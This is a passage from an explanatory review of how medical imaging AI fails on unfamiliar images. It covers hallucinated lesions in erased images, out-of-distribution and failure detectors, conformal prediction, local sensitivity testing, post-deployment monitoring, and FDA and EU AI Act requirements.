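Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate model, but it gave a diagnosis without being given the relevant slices about twice as often as GPT-5.4 did. MedGemma-27B, the only one with specialised medical training, was the least stable. Some of the changed answers may be ordinary variation between runs, although the team used the setting that minimises it.

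Gurram tested newer models on 31 October 2026, using images of the bowel, chest, breast, brain and other parts of the body. The table shows three of the nine general-purpose models alongside MedScope-4B.

| Model | Correct when the lesion is present | Reported an erased lesion | Reported a lesion in a healthy image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 41% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86% | 54% | 24% |
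| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 59% | 28% |
| MedScope-4B | 85% | 10% | 8% |

The nine models reported between 41% and 62% of the erased lesions. Gurram attributes such errors to models answering from the question instead of the image. That explanation doesn't easily account for why the models made far fewer false reports on healthy images, although the two sets of images had a different mix of body parts. Some erased images may still have contained signs of disease, since two trainee physicians who didn't know which images had been edited reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images.

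Their readings supported the erasures only in colonoscopy. There, the general-purpose models still reported 45% of the erased polyps, compared with 1% for MedScope-4B. Gurram developed MedScope-4B and trained it on this kind of image, so its lead doesn't show that it would be the better model in a clinic. But the 45% is good evidence that even very broad training doesn't guarantee that a model will stop reporting disease when the sign of it is gone.

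## Input warnings, local tests and monitoring

Broader training can reduce errors, but it doesn't show a hospital which of its own images a model will misread. Elton proposed a "warning light" that comes on when an image lies outside the range in which the model works well. He took the idea from molecular modelling, where researchers predict a compound's properties from its structure and call the range in which a model predicts well its "applicability domain".

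He suggested, for example, reducing the number of dimensions in the training data, computing the convex hull, and sending an alert for any image outside it. The reduction would have to be drastic, because in Balestriero's experiment 99% of ordinary test photographs fell outside the hull even with only 30 features.

But reducing an image to a few numbers can discard whatever makes it unusual. If a program keeps only the average brightness of a chest X-ray and the width of the heart, turning the image upside down changes neither number, so the program gives no warning. Most detectors that researchers now test use other signals.

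### Confidence, distance and disagreement

The simplest signal is softmax confidence, the probability a network gives to its top answer. A hospital could send every case below 80% to a doctor. This needs no extra training, but if the disease is rare, a network that reverts to the optimal constant solution (the single prediction that minimizes average training loss) will label an unreadable image healthy with high confidence.

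A second kind of detector measures how far an image's features *h* lie from those of the training images. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here μ is the average of the training features, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. The formula accounts for some features varying more than others. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, an image 10 units from the average on the first has a distance of 1, which is ordinary. An image 10 units from the average on the second has a distance of 10, which is extreme. Many versions measure the distance to the average of each class and use the smallest. No version can detect a difference that the features don't represent.

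A third approach is to train several networks with different random seeds, called an ensemble, and see whether they agree. Where the training data leave the right answer open, the networks may fill the gap differently. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, separates this disagreement from doubt that the networks share. For two diagnoses and *M* networks, a common measure of disagreement is

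$$H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)$$

where $p_m$ is the probability of disease from network *m*, $\bar p$ is the average, and *H* is the entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and 1 for an even chance. If two networks both give 50%, the disagreement is 1 − 1 = 0, and the image is probably ambiguous. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92.

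Dropout takes less computation than using several networks, and Elton recommends it as a substitute. The program runs the same image through a single trained network perhaps ten times, switching off random parts of the network each time. If the answers vary a lot, the prediction is uncertain. With either method, agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks that all learned to rely on the same metal tag will give the same wrong answer.

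### Strange images and wrong answers

Out-of-distribution detection identifies images that are unlike the training data, while failure detection identifies wrong answers from the model. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the model is right for 90% of the next 1,000 patients, a perfect out-of-distribution detector may flag all 1,000 to catch 100 errors. It would also miss errors on images that resemble the training data.

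*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on the first task, using 14 medical datasets. The networks had learned to classify cells in tumour tissue, surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and Alzheimer's disease on brain MRI. The strange images were fairly similar to the familiar ones. They showed, for example, other types of tumour, other operations, and strokes on brain scans. The table gives each detector's AUC for separating strange images from familiar ones.

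| Detector | Tumour tissue | Surgical video | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Dropout | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Mahalanobis distance, one late layer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| Mahalanobis distance, many layers | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

Softmax confidence was hardly better than guessing at detecting unfamiliar inputs. When the network identified an instrument as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% in the familiar videos and 94% for robotic instruments in kidney operations on pigs.

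Gutbrod and colleagues call the 0.96 in the last row potentially misleading. That detector uses early layers, which respond to edges and colours, so it is very good at detecting a change of equipment. It distinguished tissue images from different scanners with an AUC of 0.99, but did much worse on a different cell type imaged on the same scanner at the same institution. In their method, its developers also tune it on examples of strange images, which a hospital may not have.

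Softmax is hard to beat at the second task, finding wrong answers. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, using images like those in training. None of the more advanced scores consistently did better than softmax. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* cites a later medical benchmark with distribution shifts, in which no single score was best throughout.

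Newer methods may change this. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) presents a detector that uses variation in a network's features ignored by softmax. It matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. The largest gains came on ordinary photographs, so the detector still needs testing on medical images.

Detectors can also score well by recognising the hospital, much as the pneumonia networks did. If a model fails more often at one hospital than at another, a detector that identifies only the hospital can seem accurate on pooled scans even though it can't tell which scans the model fails on within either hospital. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (2026) found this problem in tests on prostate and hippocampus MRI and recommends ranking cases within each site.

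### Warnings for outlined organs and tumours

When an ensemble of networks outlines an organ or tumour, the whole outlines can be compared. Five networks give ten pairs of outlines, and the average Dice score across the pairs measures how well they agree. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tested this on brain and kidney tumours, hearts, prostates and lungs damaged by COVID-19. Some test scans came from hospitals or makes of scanner absent from the training data. Disagreement between the outlines was the most reliable warning of a poor outline overall.

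Training and running several networks takes a lot of computation. *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets* (2026) proposes a method that needs only one. The method changes the features as if the scan came from a different setting and measures how the predicted outline changes. On brain tumours, it detected failures about as well as an ensemble of three networks. Training the network to ignore such changes didn't improve its outlines and made its failures harder to detect.

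A warning also has to save more time than it takes up. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), an entropy-based filter caught about 92% of the failed outlines (those with a Dice score below 0.82). Clinicians still had to review the good outlines it flagged by mistake. The time saved depends on how long checking and correcting a flagged outline takes compared with drawing one by hand.

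#### A detector for lung-tumour scans

A network that outlines lung tumours may receive a scan of someone with a different disease, or of a different body part if a hospital's image system misroutes it. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) found that their network usually responded to such scans by confidently outlining a tumour that wasn't there.

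The RF-Deep detector passes the network's features from around each supposed tumour to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. The forest needs examples of both suitable and unsuitable scans, but 20 of each were enough for good results. The table shows the AUC for separating several kinds of unsuitable scan from new lung-cancer scans.

| Unsuitable scans | RF-Deep | Mahalanobis distance | Softmax |
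|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Chest scan, COVID-19 negative | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Kidney cancer | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Healthy pancreas | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| COVID-19, not used to train RF-Deep | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Breast cancer, not used to train RF-Deep | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

With a threshold that accepted 95% of the lung-cancer scans, RF-Deep also accepted 15% of the scans with blood clots and 26% of the COVID-negative ones. Scans with small false tumours were harder to reject. For false tumours of about 4 cubic centimetres or less, the general version of RF-Deep, meant for cases where the type of unsuitable scan is unknown, missed 69% of the scans with blood clots, while a version trained specifically for blood clots missed 6%.

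The lung-cancer scans and the unsuitable ones came from different collections, so RF-Deep may be relying partly on a scan's source to tell them apart. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan looked for such shortcuts, and the results on the two new collections are encouraging, but those collections also came from different sources than the lung-cancer scans. RF-Deep filters out unsuitable scans, and these tests don't show whether it would catch a badly drawn outline of a real lung tumour.

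### Confidence at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues tested warnings on individual answers in their November 2026 study of saliency maps. Their two networks, trained on NIH chest X-rays, each made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions about possible findings at NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the positive answers were wrong, depending on the network and site, so a good warning would have been useful.

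The most reliable signal was the margin, the distance between a network's score and the threshold for flagging a finding. Its AUC for separating correct flags from wrong ones was only 0.61–0.69, but in Hanoi, keeping the half of one network's flags with the largest margins reduced the share of false flags from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half whose saliency maps concentrated most on the chest reduced it only to 50%.

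The saliency maps added almost nothing to confidence, and for that network there is a partial explanation. The values of the class activation map, from which the saliency map comes, add up to the network's score apart from fixed constants:

$$\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v)=HW\,(z_c-b_c)$$

Here $M_c(u,v)$ is the map's value at each position for finding *c*, *H* and *W* are the map's height and width, $z_c$ is the score, and $b_c$ is the bias. The map shows where the evidence for the score lies, but it is not an independent check on the score, because a confident false alarm can rest on strong evidence inside the chest, just as a correct answer can. An error detector tuned at NIH had an AUC 0.023 lower in Hanoi when it used the maps than when it did not.

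Recalibrating a model at its training hospital may not help either. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on CheXpert to detect collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs. On X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from another hospital system, AUC was 0.07 to 0.13 lower. Temperature scaling, which the team had used to correct the networks' confidence on CheXpert, raised the average confidence of wrong answers on MIMIC-CXR for both networks and both conditions, for example from 72% to 76%.

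That increase occurred because the networks were underconfident on the CheXpert validation images, so the correction divided their logits by constants below 1. Dividing a logit of 2 by 0.8 gives 2.5, which raises a probability from 88% to 92% whether the answer is right or wrong. The correction also depended on only 202 validation images. More importantly, it didn't consistently improve calibration on MIMIC-CXR, so the constants that suited one hospital were of little use at the other.

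### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible diagnoses, and guarantees that the set contains the right one for a chosen share of patients, say 90%. A simple version works like this:

1. Set aside 99 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each image, subtract the probability the network gave to the correct diagnosis from 1. A high result means the network did badly.
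3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new image, include every diagnosis to which the network gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.65 = 35%.

If the network gives a harmless mole 50%, melanoma 40% and everything else 10%, the set contains the mole and melanoma.

The guarantee does not depend on the network's accuracy. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99, the new result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The formal assumption is exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new patients does not affect the probabilities. A new scanner can violate this assumption by making high results more common, and so can a change in prevalence if the network does worse on some diagnoses than on others.

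In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained networks on Camelyon17 tissue images from three medical centres and tested them on images from two others. The conformal prediction sets contained the right answer as often as guaranteed at the training centres, but not at the new ones. Changing the mix of labels also broke the guarantee. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new centres restored it, but these images were small patches from a few slides, so the calibration and test patches probably came from the same patients. A hospital that recalibrates on some patients and then sees others may get less reliable results.

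The guarantee also holds only on average. On pictures of skin lesions, the sets contained the right answer more often than the target rate for moles and less often for melanoma. The sets can also be nearly useless when there are only two possible diagnoses. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a program could meet a 90% target by answering "benign or malignant" for 90% of patients and giving a wrong single answer for the rest.

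Other studies support these warnings. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used tabular data from the COVID-19 period, not images. The target was for 90% of prediction sets to contain the right answer, but after the shift the share ranged from 12% to 100%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) mixed 10% corrupted photographs into a test set. Standard conformal prediction met its 90% target overall but fell short on the images where the classifier was least reliable. The paper's proposed method gave those images larger sets.

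### Testing on a hospital's own patients

None of these warnings tells a hospital how often the model will miss disease in its own patients. To find out, staff can run the model on recent cases from their own scanners and compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. The precision of the sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients with the disease. By the normal approximation, the number needed is

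$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

where *s* is the expected sensitivity, *d* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of five percentage points,

$$n=\frac{3.84\times0.9\times0.1}{0.05^2}\approx138$$

or roughly 140 patients with the disease. The total number of patients depends on the prevalence.

| Prevalence | Consecutive patients needed for about 140 with the disease |
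|---|---|
| 30% | 470 |
| 10% | 1,400 |
| 2% | 7,000 |

A smaller test can still reveal a severe loss of performance, but not a moderate one. With 50 diseased patients, the margin of error is about eight points. With 20, the formula gives an impossible range of 77% to 103%, which shows that the approximation no longer works. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) found that other common methods for calculating such ranges can also fail on small test sets. For one popular method applied to test sets of 50 cases, it found that every serious failure in the ranges for accuracy occurred where the classes were unbalanced.

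Staff could save work by searching the records for patients with the disease, but records include only disease that somebody found, so the sample may contain too many easy cases. Several images of one patient don't count as several patients. To get the same precision for men and women separately, the hospital needs about 140 patients of each sex with the disease.

#### Running the model silently

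In a silent trial, the model processes new patients' images as they arrive, but doctors don't see its answers. This tests the whole route from scanner to result, which a carefully prepared collection of old images may not. It could reveal that software crops the images differently, reverses black and white, or sends abdominal scans to a chest model. Patients aren't exposed to the model's mistakes, and its answers can't influence the diagnoses that staff will use to judge it.

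#### Resetting the threshold

The threshold needs a local check even if the AUC looks good. In Chapagai and colleagues' chest X-ray study, one network detected 42% of the X-rays with fluid inside the lungs at NIH, but only about 1 of 121 at Stanford with the same threshold. Its AUC for this condition at Stanford was 0.83, so it still ranked the X-rays reasonably well. Sensitivity rose for some other findings, so a single correction for all findings would not have worked.

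A hospital can choose a new threshold from its own cases, for example the highest one that still flags 90% of the diseased patients. It should check that threshold on different patients, because it will look slightly too good on the cases used to choose it. Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms, and changing it in either direction can't correct a model that ranks diseased and healthy patients poorly.

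### Monitoring after changes

After a scanner or software change, the quickest check is to compare the model's answers for the same patients under the old and new setups. If the scanner's reconstruction software changes, staff can process stored raw data with both versions and run the model on each, as in Soliman's nodule study. For a new slide scanner, they can rescan old slides. Staff don't have to wait for new diagnoses to see how many patients would get a different answer, but the comparison doesn't show which answer is right.

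Hospitals can also track how many patients the model flags. Suppose a model flags 10% of 1,000 patients a week. If patients are independent, the weekly count will fall between about 81 and 119 in 95% of weeks. If an update shifts every logit and the model starts flagging 150 patients a week, the change will be obvious.

A loss of sensitivity can be almost invisible in these counts. At a prevalence of 2%, 20 patients a week have the disease. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, the model flags 16 of them instead of 18, a difference too small to notice among 100 flags. The hospital needs confirmed diagnoses to detect such a loss, and at this rate it would take about seven weeks to collect 140 patients with the disease.

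Even confirmed diagnoses can make a model seem more sensitive than it is if doctors investigate flagged patients more thoroughly than others. For example, a model might flag 80 of 100 patients who have a disease. If doctors confirm all 80 but find only 10 of the other 20, the records will contain 90 patients with the disease, and the model will seem to have a sensitivity of 80/90, or 89%, instead of 80%. Having a doctor reread a random sample of unflagged images would help to correct this, although the sample must be large when the disease is rare.

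Measures of how much the images have changed are useful for deciding when to investigate, but they can't replace these checks. In the chest X-ray study, how saliency maps changed between hospitals depended on the finding and the network, and a change in the maps didn't show whether the model had become less accurate.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most diagnostic imaging software as a medical device. US law lets a manufacturer submit, along with the product, a plan for future changes such as retraining the model for another make of scanner. In final guidance from December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects.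 If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions: Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations*, recommends that manufacturers describe their training and test data, report performance in relevant groups of patients, and explain any plans to monitor performance after sale. In September 2025, the agency also asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect a decline. Neither document requires each hospital to run a local test. The law does require manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices.

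The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets binding requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body, including most diagnostic imaging software. Article 10 requires development and test data to reflect the setting where people will use the system, including its geography, as far as the intended purpose requires. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use a system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions and report serious incidents.

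These duties, originally due to start on 2 August 2027, don't yet apply to medical devices. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the European Commission's proposal for the delay, the later date was for products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices, so the date for imaging software should be 2 August 2028. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would remove many of the Act's direct duties for medical devices, so the requirements may change before then. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, including those that use AI.
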